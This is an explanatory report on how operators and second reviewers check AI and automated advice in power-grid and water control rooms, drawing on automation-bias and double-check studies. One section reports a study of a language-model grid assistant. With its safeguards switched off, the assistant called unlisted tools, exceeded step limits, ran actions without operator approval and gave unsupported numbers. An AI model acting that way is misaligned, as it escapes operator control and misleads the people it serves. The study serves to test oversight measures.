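GridOptions was designed to calculate the flows for every relevant substation layout and then build plans for the whole day. It discards any layout in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid, so it would not have offered the third action in the example above. It then picks 20 to 30 plans that differ in how heavily they load the lines and how much switching they need.

TenneT found that a new set of plans every day could overwhelm operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan before using it. Because of this, and because the calculations were slow, the first deployment tests a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. Staff update the list perhaps once a month, after evaluating new plans with operators. Much of the review therefore happens at a quieter time, but the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list.

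Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. They don't report how often operators accepted a plan or how often a rejected plan would have worked, so the figure measures the quality of the plans but not of the operators' review.

A menu of recommended plans can leave out the best options without anyone noticing. Groeneveld and colleagues compared two search methods on one highly congested day in the Dutch grid. They scored plans on line loading, the number of switches, the complexity of the layout and the time spent away from the normal layout. An exact method found all 83 of the best possible trade-offs, including plans with no overload, and one type of these needed only one switch. An evolutionary method found nine of the 83, and every plan it produced left an overload. An operator who saw only the evolutionary method's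 menu could reasonably conclude that switching couldn't clear the overload, and so pay for redispatch.

Operators' opinions of such plans are encouraging but limited. In *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026), researchers studied 71 past days with the German transmission operators. An initial assessment found all the proposed switching plausible but in need of further study. The researchers couldn't fairly compare the proposals with what operators had done, because the operators had newer forecasts and faced constraints that the model left out.

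An operator's reasons for rejecting a plan are more useful than a yes or no. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) asked operators whether they would use the switching plans they were shown and, if not, why. They turned the answers into constraints for future software, such as the need to coordinate with neighbouring grids. A control room could collect the same information during normal work by asking operators for a short reason with each rejection.

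### Learning agents, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, much of the research concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions on a simulated grid and learns from the results. A competition run by RTE, the French transmission operator, encouraged this work. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an agent based on a method that DeepMind developed for board games. The agent ranked possible switching actions, software simulated them, and the operator made the final choice.

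According to Groeneveld and colleagues, this agent reduced the need for redispatch but took substantial training and computing. The tools operators are now testing rely mainly on search, partly because fast calculations can evaluate thousands of plans a second. Learned models may return because they are fast. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate their exact method so that it could give advice in near real time, but a reviewer could then no longer be sure that the list contains every good trade-off.

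### Language-model assistants

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes an RTE system in which one language-model agent plans a grid study and others run the simulations. An expert approves the plan before it starts and validates critical actions. In early tests, an agent completed a contingency analysis in several steps, but the researchers haven't yet published success rates.

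A full analysis can be too long for a language model to process, so the system filters out limit violations it treats as unimportant and summarises the rest. The operator can still request the details, and should do so before relying on a summary that shows no problems.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, report much more detailed tests. They built an assistant for a simulated 46-line version of the Greek transmission grid. An operator types a request, such as a question about tomorrow's wind forecast, and the language model chooses a tool and fills in the details. Separate software checks the model's choice, runs the calculation and puts the numbers in the answer.

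That software enforces four safeguards. The researchers tested each one by switching it off.

| Safeguard | How it works | Result with it switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | The model can use only nine listed tools | All 9 attempts to use an unlisted tool passed this check |
| Step limit | Each request allows at most five tool calls | 33 of 78 runs exceeded the limit, one with 14 calls |
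| Operator approval | Certain actions wait until the operator approves them | All 45 requests for such actions ran without approval |
| Sourced numbers | Software takes every number from a calculation or the request | 9 of 132 runs gave the operator unsupported numbers |

Approval uses a code that works once, for one user and one exact request, and expires after five minutes by default. The model therefore can't get approval for one action and use it to carry out another.

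The main test had 118 tasks, which the researchers ran five times each, for 590 runs. The tasks included ordinary questions, missing data, failed services and attempts to trick the assistant. The assistant completed 93.7 percent of the runs successfully, and the four safeguards held in all 590. They also held in 1,416 runs with four language models. The checks added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to each request.

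The safeguards didn't stop the assistant from answering the wrong question. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, or about 3.5 percent, it chose the wrong tool or the wrong details. Five of these answers used a similar but incorrect dataset, such as solar output instead of wind. Three used the wrong hour, two the wrong day, and one the wrong number of records. Every figure came from a real calculation, which could make the mistakes more convincing.

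At that rate, an operator who asked 30 questions in a shift would get about one such answer. Real questions may be easier or harder than the test tasks. The main model was small enough for a utility to run on a single graphics processor, and stronger models may make fewer mistakes.

An attentive operator could catch all 11, because each answer shows the name of the data, the time and the tool. But no operators took part in the study, so it didn't measure how many they would catch. Mylonas and colleagues plan to use a simulated control room to test whether people notice wrong sources.

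The approval test has a similar gap because test software played the operator and approved the proposals automatically. In three of 60 ordinary approval runs, the assistant proposed to simulate the failure of one line when the request named two. The approval step made the action wait, but only a person who read the proposal would have noticed the error. The actions that needed approval, a line-failure simulation and two forecasting jobs, were also mild, and the assistant had no tool for opening a breaker.

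The researchers also replaced the language model with fixed rules for interpreting requests. The safeguards still held. The rule-based system completed 77.4 percent of ordinary tasks, while the language model completed 92.5 percent in the same comparison. A utility whose operators ask a small set of predictable questions might prefer the rules, because engineers can test them completely.

### How often people override the software

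Most operating records come from older software. The British and Californian systems described here use conventional algorithms to choose which power stations and batteries should run. Their records show how people work with automated advice, but not how well people judge advice from a learned model.

Britain's system operator, NESO, balances supply and demand by accepting offers from power stations and batteries to change their output. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as a case in which the control room uses one unit when it could have used a cheaper one. The skip rate is the share of balancing energy affected.

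Dyke, who directs NESO's system operations, reports in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the skip rate fell from 43 percent in January 2025 to 32 percent in December. For batteries, the average fell from 49 percent in the first half of 2025 to 38 percent in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). Modo Energy, a market-data company, reached a less favourable conclusion in *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026). Both could be right if the battery rate rose during 2026 but stayed below its level of a year earlier.

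Most of these skips seem to have causes other than engineers rejecting the software's advice. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* reports an investigation that examined 25 possible explanations and reached its main results in April 2026. Individual engineers' discretion had only a weak effect. The dispatch software and lost communication with power stations each had a moderate effect. The way the control room divided work between zones had a strong effect, as did units that looked available but were on standby to steady the grid's frequency. A unit can therefore count as skipped even when an engineer followed the software exactly.

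The cost of skips was fairly small. *Materiality of skip rates* (2025), by NESO's consultants LCP Delta, estimates it at £26.56 million for January to September 2025, or about £2.95 million a month. LCP Delta considers this an overestimate for the decisions it covers, because the calculation assumes that engineers knew in advance how much energy they would need. But the estimate excludes actions taken to relieve overloaded lines, which are the decisions most like the example above.

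Some skips save money. Suppose the owner of a battery behind a congested line keeps trying to sell power that the line can't carry. Paying the owner to stop may be the cheapest choice at that moment, but the owner can then try to sell the same power again, and NESO has to pay again. An engineer who chooses another unit may lower the total cost, but the calculation still records a skip because it treats each five-minute period separately. NESO consulted in autumn 2026 on a more consistent approach to these batteries.

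The British record therefore can't show whether overrides helped overall. NESO would need the same kind of record as the agencies at Lake Mendocino, with costs compared over several hours. A utility using an AI tool would need this too, because if it scores its operators over too short a period, it will count some of their best decisions as false rejections.

In California, operators override an input to the market software instead of its result. They can raise or lower the demand forecast by hand before the software uses it, for example to have more generation ready in the evening as solar output falls. Comparing the adjusted forecast with actual demand would not show whether the adjustment helped, because an operator may deliberately set the forecast too high to create a safety margin. A fair test would also count the shortages the margin prevented and the cost of the extra generation.

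### How much to leave to the software

The strongest argument for automating more actions is again the number of decisions. Dyke reports more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or roughly 280 an hour. NESO's newer dispatch software can send hundreds of instructions to batteries and small units with one command, so an engineer can realistically review only the batch, not each instruction.

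Other organisations are more cautious. ERCOT's 2025 review listed language-model assistants only as a possibility. Picault and Goubet argue that agents should assist experts, not replace them. The researchers who worked with the German operators also want a person to review the result, because real substations have constraints that the model doesn't include.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because some decisions have more serious consequences and are harder to reverse than others. A poor instruction to one small battery does little harm and is soon corrected, but a mistake in opening a line or splitting a substation may stay hidden until something else fails. In the example, the utility could safely let software dispatch batteries within fixed limits. The operator should still decide whether to open line A, and has almost three hours to confirm that line D is really in service.

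## How often a single reviewer catches an error

An operator who has three hours to confirm that line D is in service may still not check, or may check and misread the result. Since the early 1990s, researchers have measured how often people miss errors like this, usually by giving them an automated aid that is occasionally wrong. People followed most of the wrong advice in some experiments and very little of it in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on who took part and whether the task resembled their work.

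### The first experiments

The founding experiments used flight simulations on personal computers, with conventional automation as the aid, not learned models. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without a computer aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. In about 67 minutes, 100 events required a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It was right about 88 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who checked could have caught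 every error.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35 percent. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Researchers call missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error. A utility mainly risks omission errors with a tool that warns of failing pumps, and commission errors with one that recommends reservoir releases.

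The students followed the aid's instructions even though they underestimated how many events it announced. They guessed about 81 percent, when the actual figure was 94 percent. Overrating the aid therefore doesn't explain these mistakes.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a study of how people monitor automation over time. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

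People whose only task was to monitor the system detected its failures efficiently, however reliable it was. The lapse in monitoring therefore occurred only when the automation performed steadily and people also had other work, as is broadly the case in most control rooms.

### Experts doing their own work

Neither experiment tested people on a job they knew well, and later research suggests that this matters a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews user studies of AI decision-support systems. It counts nine that found automation bias and four that found little or none, although its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

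Five of the studies that found bias recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. These workers had no stake in what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and earned more by working fast. Two other studies recruited people with relevant training, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unrelated to their work. The other three studies that found bias gave experts tasks like those in their own work, and found much weaker evidence of it. All four studies that found little or no bias also gave experts familiar tasks.

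This is good news for utilities, whose reviewers are usually experts doing their own jobs. But we can't tell from the survey whether expertise was the cause. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict something, and Ziadeh and Knoche note that people rely on AI more when a task involves prediction. People can often check a diagnosis of a present condition on the spot, but they have to wait to check a prediction. By that reasoning, a water manager reviewing an inflow forecast is at greater risk of bias than a grid operator who can simulate a switching plan before accepting it.

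Some of the most realistic evidence comes from nuclear operators. Earlier research on automation had suggested a trade-off, in which more automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this prediction in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, and did not find the trade-off. In a reply to a critic, they drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies to question how well general models of automation predict outcomes in complex work. Their experiment gives reason to doubt simple laws about people and machines, but it doesn't show how well operators would review a learned model, because it tested conventional automation.

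More recent experiments with AI advice have found low rates of bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above or below 25 percent, then could revise their answer after seeing an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and introducing one in the other 38.

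The researchers report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7 percent. This figure isn't comparable to the 65 percent of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Suppose the experts were initially right every time the AI was wrong. If the AI was wrong in 100 assessments, their catch rate would be 62 percent; if it was wrong in 300, the rate would be 87 percent. To interpret a low "bias rate" in a vendor's brochure, a utility would need to know how many wrong recommendations the reviewers saw.

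*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants first made their own identification, then received advice and could change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent in the West Point sample and 3.9 percent in the public sample. The experiment measured only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, so it can't show how often people would overlook a problem the AI never mentioned.

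### Experiments in simulated control rooms

Two simulator studies of AI advice come close to the work of a utility, though neither measures a catch rate.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students with an average age of 25, and the analysis covered 87 of them. The first of four groups had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had software that filtered out less important alarms, and the third had the filter and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same tools as the third, plus an AI that detected faults early, explained the likely consequences and listed the steps to recover. Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the AI.

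| Fault in the plant | Change when participants had the AI |
|---|---|
| Automatic control of the tank pressure fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| The main nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, safer outcomes |
| A cooling fault threatens to overheat the reactor and sets off a flood of alarms | More alarms acknowledged, no other significant change |

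The AI sped people up in the two easier scenarios but made little difference in the one where they most needed help. It didn't significantly change the share of participants who failed to control the fault in any scenario. In the alarm flood, the group with the simple filter failed less often than the group without it. That result is tentative because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between those two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance.

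All three scenarios tested whether good advice helps students deal with a broken plant. They did not test whether students notice bad advice, which is a different skill. A student who followed every step from the AI without thinking might have scored very well.

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States studied ACAT, a tool that uses a neural network to recommend remedial actions when contingency analysis finds a problem. The published pilot had one participant, who worked through seven scenarios in a replica control room, with and without ACAT.

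The participant was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, one of which the participant solved from memory. ACAT often recommended shedding load (disconnecting customers), which operators do only as a last resort. The participant, an expert, rejected this advice, as a reviewer should, and resolved the scenarios without shedding load.

But the participant may have rejected too many of ACAT's recommendations. In two scenarios, solutions found with ACAT required less disruptive changes to the grid than those found without it, even though the participant's trust in ACAT remained low. In many scenarios, the participant avoided the tool because reading its output took longer than solving the problem without it. For example, ACAT identified substations by number, but operators know them by name, so the participant had to translate each recommendation first.

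One mistake happened after the review. The participant had tested a plan that cleared every violation, but skipped a step when carrying it out, confident that the rest would be enough. The simulated grid stayed outside its limits. Software could catch this by comparing an operator's actions with the plan they tested.

The pilot had only one participant and used an early prototype, so it can't show how operators in general behave. It is useful because it shows how an awkward display can make a review fail before anyone has judged the advice.

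### Why reviewers miss errors, and what might help

Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that several different mechanisms lead people to miss errors, although the word "over-reliance" suggests laziness or too much trust. Training and new procedures, the usual responses, don't address all of these mechanisms, they argue, so the remedy has to suit the cause.

Rare errors are a problem because people stop expecting them. In Skitka's study, students encountered an error by the aid every five or six minutes. If an AI is wrong once in 200 recommendations, an operator who reviews five per shift will see an error about once every 40 shifts. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people stayed more alert when reliability varied. No utility would deliberately make its forecasts worse, but it can insert errors in a simulator.

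Another option is to show operators how uncertain the AI is about each recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. A general warning is probably too weak, since Skitka's students were warned and still followed most of the wrong instructions. An operator needs to know which particular recommendations to doubt, and a wide spread in an ensemble forecast can show this. But a model can be confident and wrong, and a reviewer who relies on the display will then give the wrong recommendation the least checking.

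A utility could also add software that flags suspicious recommendations, but false alarms limit how much it helps. Suppose 20 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and the software flags 90 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the good ones. It produces 18 correct warnings and about 200 false ones, so 11 out of 12 warnings are false, and operators learn to ignore them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites research from 1985 showing that a person with an automated aid may outperform the person alone only when false alarms are relatively rare.

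The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made harmful switches at about the same rate, roughly 7 percent, with and without time pressure, but their mistakes seemed to be larger under pressure. This gives some reason to doubt a forced delay, in which the software blocks the accept button for a minute or so, because extra time may reduce the size of a mistake without making it less likely.

A delay also uses time that the operator may need. In the earlier example of a line that could stay overloaded for 15 minutes, the operator had ten minutes for analysis. A minute spent looking at a locked button would be better spent on a specific task, such as reading the meter on the line that the AI assumes is in service.

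Workload makes checking harder, and an AI doesn't always reduce it. The students in Skitka's study found the task equally difficult with and without the aid. In the ACAT pilot, heart measurements suggested more mental effort with the tool in at least three of the six scenarios analysed, although the participant reported little difference overall. Ziadeh and Knoche add that people depend more on AI as they have more variables to consider.

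The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions marked as coming from an AI if doing so took a little extra effort. People with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer of these suggestions.

This finding complicates the practice of asking operators for a reason when they reject a recommendation, which would otherwise help a utility learn from them. If the software accepts approval with one click, agreeing is easier than rejecting. The control room could ask for a short reason in both cases, at least for serious decisions. A note such as "Meter on D checked" takes a few seconds to type and shows what the operator looked at.

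A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent view. In the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own hypothesis. When they formed a hypothesis first and used the AI to test it, they tended to rely on it more appropriately and make more accurate decisions.

Of the remedies tested, having reviewers give their own answer before seeing the AI's has the most encouraging evidence, and it needs little new software. At a dam, the duty engineer could write down a rough range for the release, based on the gauges and the official forecast, before opening the AI's recommendation. A large difference between the two would call for an explanation. The method takes time, so it suits a few important decisions a day but not the coagulant dose at a treatment plant. It also isn't a complete defence, since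 the pathology experts and the participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* all gave their own answer first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Finally, a reviewer may have nothing to compare the recommendation with. If the screen shows only the AI's proposed release, even an excellent engineer can do little more than judge whether the number looks odd. Independent information is necessary, but the students in Skitka's study had accurate gauges and still made the errors. Skitka distinguishes people who never look at the other information from those who see it but give it too little weight. Placing the meter reading beside the recommendation could help an operator who wouldn't otherwise check it, but would do less for one who has seen the reading and prefers the AI's version.

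### What explanations add

Developers often propose explanations to help people judge AI advice. A local explanation covers one recommendation, for example by listing the measurements that influenced it most. A global explanation describes the whole model, including its training data and known weaknesses. Both usually come from the model or its developers, so neither gives the reviewer independent evidence such as a river gauge reading.

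Tests of explanations have produced conflicting results. Ziadeh and Knoche describe studies in which people trusted a system more and considered its advice for longer after seeing evidence against the recommendation. In other studies, such evidence only added mental work. A summary of a model's training and biases reduced automation bias in some studies but showed no effect in others. Explanations also made people more confident in one system and more doubtful of another.

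Greater trust helps only if the advice is right, because a persuasive explanation can lead a reviewer to accept wrong advice that would have looked suspicious without it. Complicated explanations can also overload reviewers. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people with too much to process either accept the AI's advice to save effort or stop using it, and researchers don't yet know why people react differently.

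Letting people adjust the model can have a similar effect. Those who choose some of its inputs or settings may trust the result too much because they think it reflects their own knowledge. A water manager who has corrected the soil moisture input to a forecast should therefore check the forecast at least as carefully as a manager who hasn't changed anything.

Results on global explanations may conflict partly because the tasks differed. The explanations helped people who worked with numerical data and couldn't easily see why the model made a prediction, but they helped less when people could read the text and judge for themselves. If this pattern holds, a water manager would benefit more from learning which floods a model was trained on than from a list of the inputs behind today's forecast. A grid operator would probably gain more from a simulation of the proposed action than from either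 kind of explanation.

People also use an AI differently as they gain experience with it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this. They distinguish the effects of first seeing an algorithm's advice, getting used to it, and later losing it. An operator might check everything in the first month, approve by habit after a year and then perform worse than before if the AI fails. Another might become more sceptical after an early mistake. An explanation or a delay that works in a one-hour experiment could therefore stop working once operators are used to it.

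### Person and AI together against either alone

A reviewer who catches few of an AI's errors can still make better decisions with the AI than without it. Skitka's experiment is a good example because its results can be separated by whether the aid was right or wrong. The last column shows the calculated score for a person who always followed the aid.

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Correct by always following the aid |
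|---|---|---|---|
| 88 the aid got right | 71.85 | 83.03 | 88 |
| 12 the aid got wrong | 11.83 | 5.64 | 0 |
| **All 100** | **83.68** | **88.67** | **88** |

Across all 100 events, the aid raised the average score by about five. Skitka and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the 12 events the aid got wrong. The last column shows that people with the aid gained 5.64 correct answers by catching its errors and lost 4.97 by failing to respond properly when it was right, so their judgement added less than one correct answer in 100.

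The same calculation works for any reviewer. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. If every catch leads to the right action, the reviewer makes the final decisions more accurate than the AI alone only when:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose an AI is wrong 5 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 60 percent of its errors. This adds 3 correct decisions per 100, but the gain is lost if the reviewer also rejects more than about 3.2 percent of the AI's correct recommendations. If a new version of the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time and the reviewer catches the same share of errors, that limit falls to about 0.6 percent. A reviewer who improved the old version's results could therefore make the new version's worse while working the same way.

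This formula treats all mistakes as equal, but they rarely are at a dam or on the grid. Preventing one release that would flood a town can justify many needless refusals that each waste a little water. A utility should therefore multiply the number of each kind of mistake by the harm it causes before deciding whether review is worthwhile. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as instructions to small batteries, the unweighted formula is more accurate.

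*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI frequently fail to outperform the better of the two working alone. The paper's own experiment was an exception. In a classroom game, 69 participants decided how much stock to order for a product. The task is somewhat like running a reservoir, since the player must hold enough for uncertain demand while storage costs money and deliveries arrive late.

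Baek and colleagues compared five arrangements. Higher scores mean more profit.

| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the conventional algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model alone, using the conventional algorithm | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by that language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

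In a game studied by Baek and colleagues, people who saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning, then decided for themselves, did better than the model alone. The researchers estimate that at least 30 to 60 percent of players, depending on the product, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. Part of the benefit came from players noticing problems the model missed, such as an order that would never arrive. No one in the game worked without advice, so the fair comparison is with people who had a conventional algorithm, as most utilities do.

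In the arrangement shown in the table's last row, the model made every decision and the player could give it general instructions every four rounds. This scored slightly lower than the model alone and well below the arrangement in which people made each decision. That is some evidence for keeping a person involved in each decision, rather than only supervising, when decisions are few enough. But it comes from a game played by students, and the models used have since been overtaken by stronger ones, which would leave less for a person to add.

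How much a person changes a forecast may also matter. In a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies, cited by Baek and colleagues, Fildes and others found that small adjustments to an algorithm's forecast tended to make it less accurate, while large ones tended to improve it. A plausible reason is that people make large changes when they have information the algorithm lacks, and small ones out of habit. The same could be true of a water manager who trims every recommended release by 3 percent.

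## Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. In several experiments, pairs did no better than one person, either because both made the same mistakes or because each relied on the other and checked less.

### Four arrangements

Utilities can involve a second person in four main ways. They can require two people to act before anything happens, or have someone independently repeat the analysis from the original information. They can also have a supervisor review and sign the result, or have a colleague watch and speak up.

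| Arrangement | Example | How an error can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Both must act | A grid operator gives a switching order by phone and a worker at the substation opens the breaker | The worker carries out the order correctly, but the plan behind it is wrong |
| Independent check | At a nuclear plant, an inspector checks that a technician has put a backup generator back in service | The inspector takes the technician's word for it |
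| Supervisor signs | A Corps division approves a major deviation from a water control manual | The supervisor reads only the summary |
| Colleague watches | Two operators share the same reactor control panels | Each assumes that the other is looking |

The number of people who agree can overstate how much independent checking took place. At Wivenhoe, four engineers agreed without each doing a separate analysis. The law rarely specifies how a second review should be arranged. The EU AI Act requires two people to verify a result only for biometric identification, so a utility has to choose its own arrangement.

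The second check can sometimes come after the action. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give the example of a backup generator that a technician takes offline and tests every Monday. They assume that the technician forgets to put it back in service after 1 test in 100, and that an inspector who checks immediately afterwards misses this 1 time in 10. The generator is then out of service 0.1 percent of the time because of this error. Another check four days later, with a 5 percent chance of missing the problem, cuts that to about 0.06 percent. A later check works here because the error does no harm until someone needs the generator, but it would not help with a dam release that has already gone downstream.

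### The arithmetic of dependence

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of wrong recommendations, and a recommendation goes ahead only if both accept it. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of wrong recommendations will get past both. But some errors are hard for everyone to see, and the first reviewer may influence the second. Dependence between reviewers is how much more likely the second is to miss an error when the first has missed it.

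Swain and Guttmann show how much dependence between mistakes can matter, using two valves that an operator has to reopen after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open, and the chance of forgetting any one valve is 1 in 100. Treating the two mistakes as independent gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both valves stay closed. If the valves are side by side and an operator who forgets one always forgets the other, the true chance is 1 in 100.

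Their handbook has formulas for the cases in between. In the table, *p* is the second reviewer's own miss probability, here 10 percent.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first one missed | With *p* = 10% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
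| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

On one reading of the formula for high dependence, the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake half the time and otherwise works normally. The mistake is repeated one time in seven for moderate dependence and one time in twenty for low dependence.

These fractions come largely from expert judgement rather than measurements of people working in pairs. An analyst also has to judge which level applies, and moving from low to high almost quadruples the errors that get through. The formulas are most useful for showing how quickly the benefit of a second reviewer shrinks.

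They also account only for errors that make later errors more likely. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) points out that an error can also make a later success more likely, for example when someone finds a mistake and everyone becomes more careful. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model of how a first failure changes the situation in which people take later actions.

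Adding a second reviewer may also change *p*. The formulas assume that the second reviewer has their usual miss rate and that the first works as carefully as before, but people often make less effort when they share a task, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

### Experiments with pairs

In the 2000 journal article *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues tested the effect of having a second person keep watch, using the same flight simulation they had used for people working alone. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the other 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped to watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

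Across people working alone and in pairs, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people had each independently followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, both would have followed the same wrong instruction only about 1.8 times out of six.

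Training on automation bias helped more than the extra person did. Participants who learned about the bias and how to prevent it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling people they must verify every instruction didn't help significantly, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one.

That experiment didn't record how often each person checked, so it couldn't show why pairs did no better. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recorded this in a simulated chemical plant control room for *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, could verify each of 144 automatic diagnoses by opening two raw readings. Some were solely responsible for this task, while others shared it with a partner who sat behind a partition.

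People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while people working with a partner each checked 85. At least one partner checked in 125 cases, which was not significantly better than one person alone. If each partner had checked independently and as often as someone working alone, the pair would have covered about 137.

The partners couldn't see each other's screens or talk, so the shortfall came from lower effort, not copying. But the two groups reported similar motivation, so a utility probably couldn't detect the problem by asking reviewers how hard they were trying.

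People in teams seem to monitor automation better when they know someone will look at their individual results. In two further experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek told some participants that only the team's performance would count. These participants individually found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than one person. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance did about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

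The order of the checks can matter too. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. A utility could have this problem if its best engineer always reviews first.

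McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed the evidence from outside healthcare and found only nine studies, in aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. The review may include some of the experiments above, so it shouldn't count as entirely separate evidence. Nine studies of mostly fair quality also can't rule out a benefit for experts doing their own work.

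### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have tested double checks with working professionals. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, each nurse compares the medicine with the original order. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other something that could influence the result, such as the expected dose.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes a study in which observers followed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. For 92.5 percent of these, the check was primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Only 36 doses, or 1 percent, received an independent check. Among the doses that required a double check, doing one was not significantly associated with fewer errors.

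Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when they didn't have to, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for these than for doses where a double-check was optional and they didn't do one. Nurses may have asked for help when something looked wrong, which would make the second check more useful. Or the nurses who asked may have been more careful anyway.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested properly independent checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through two-hour simulations with errors planted among the medicines. The last column of the table shows what pairs would have caught, calculated as if each nurse had worked as well as when alone and the two nurses' misses had been unrelated.

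| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught with an independent double check | Expected if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

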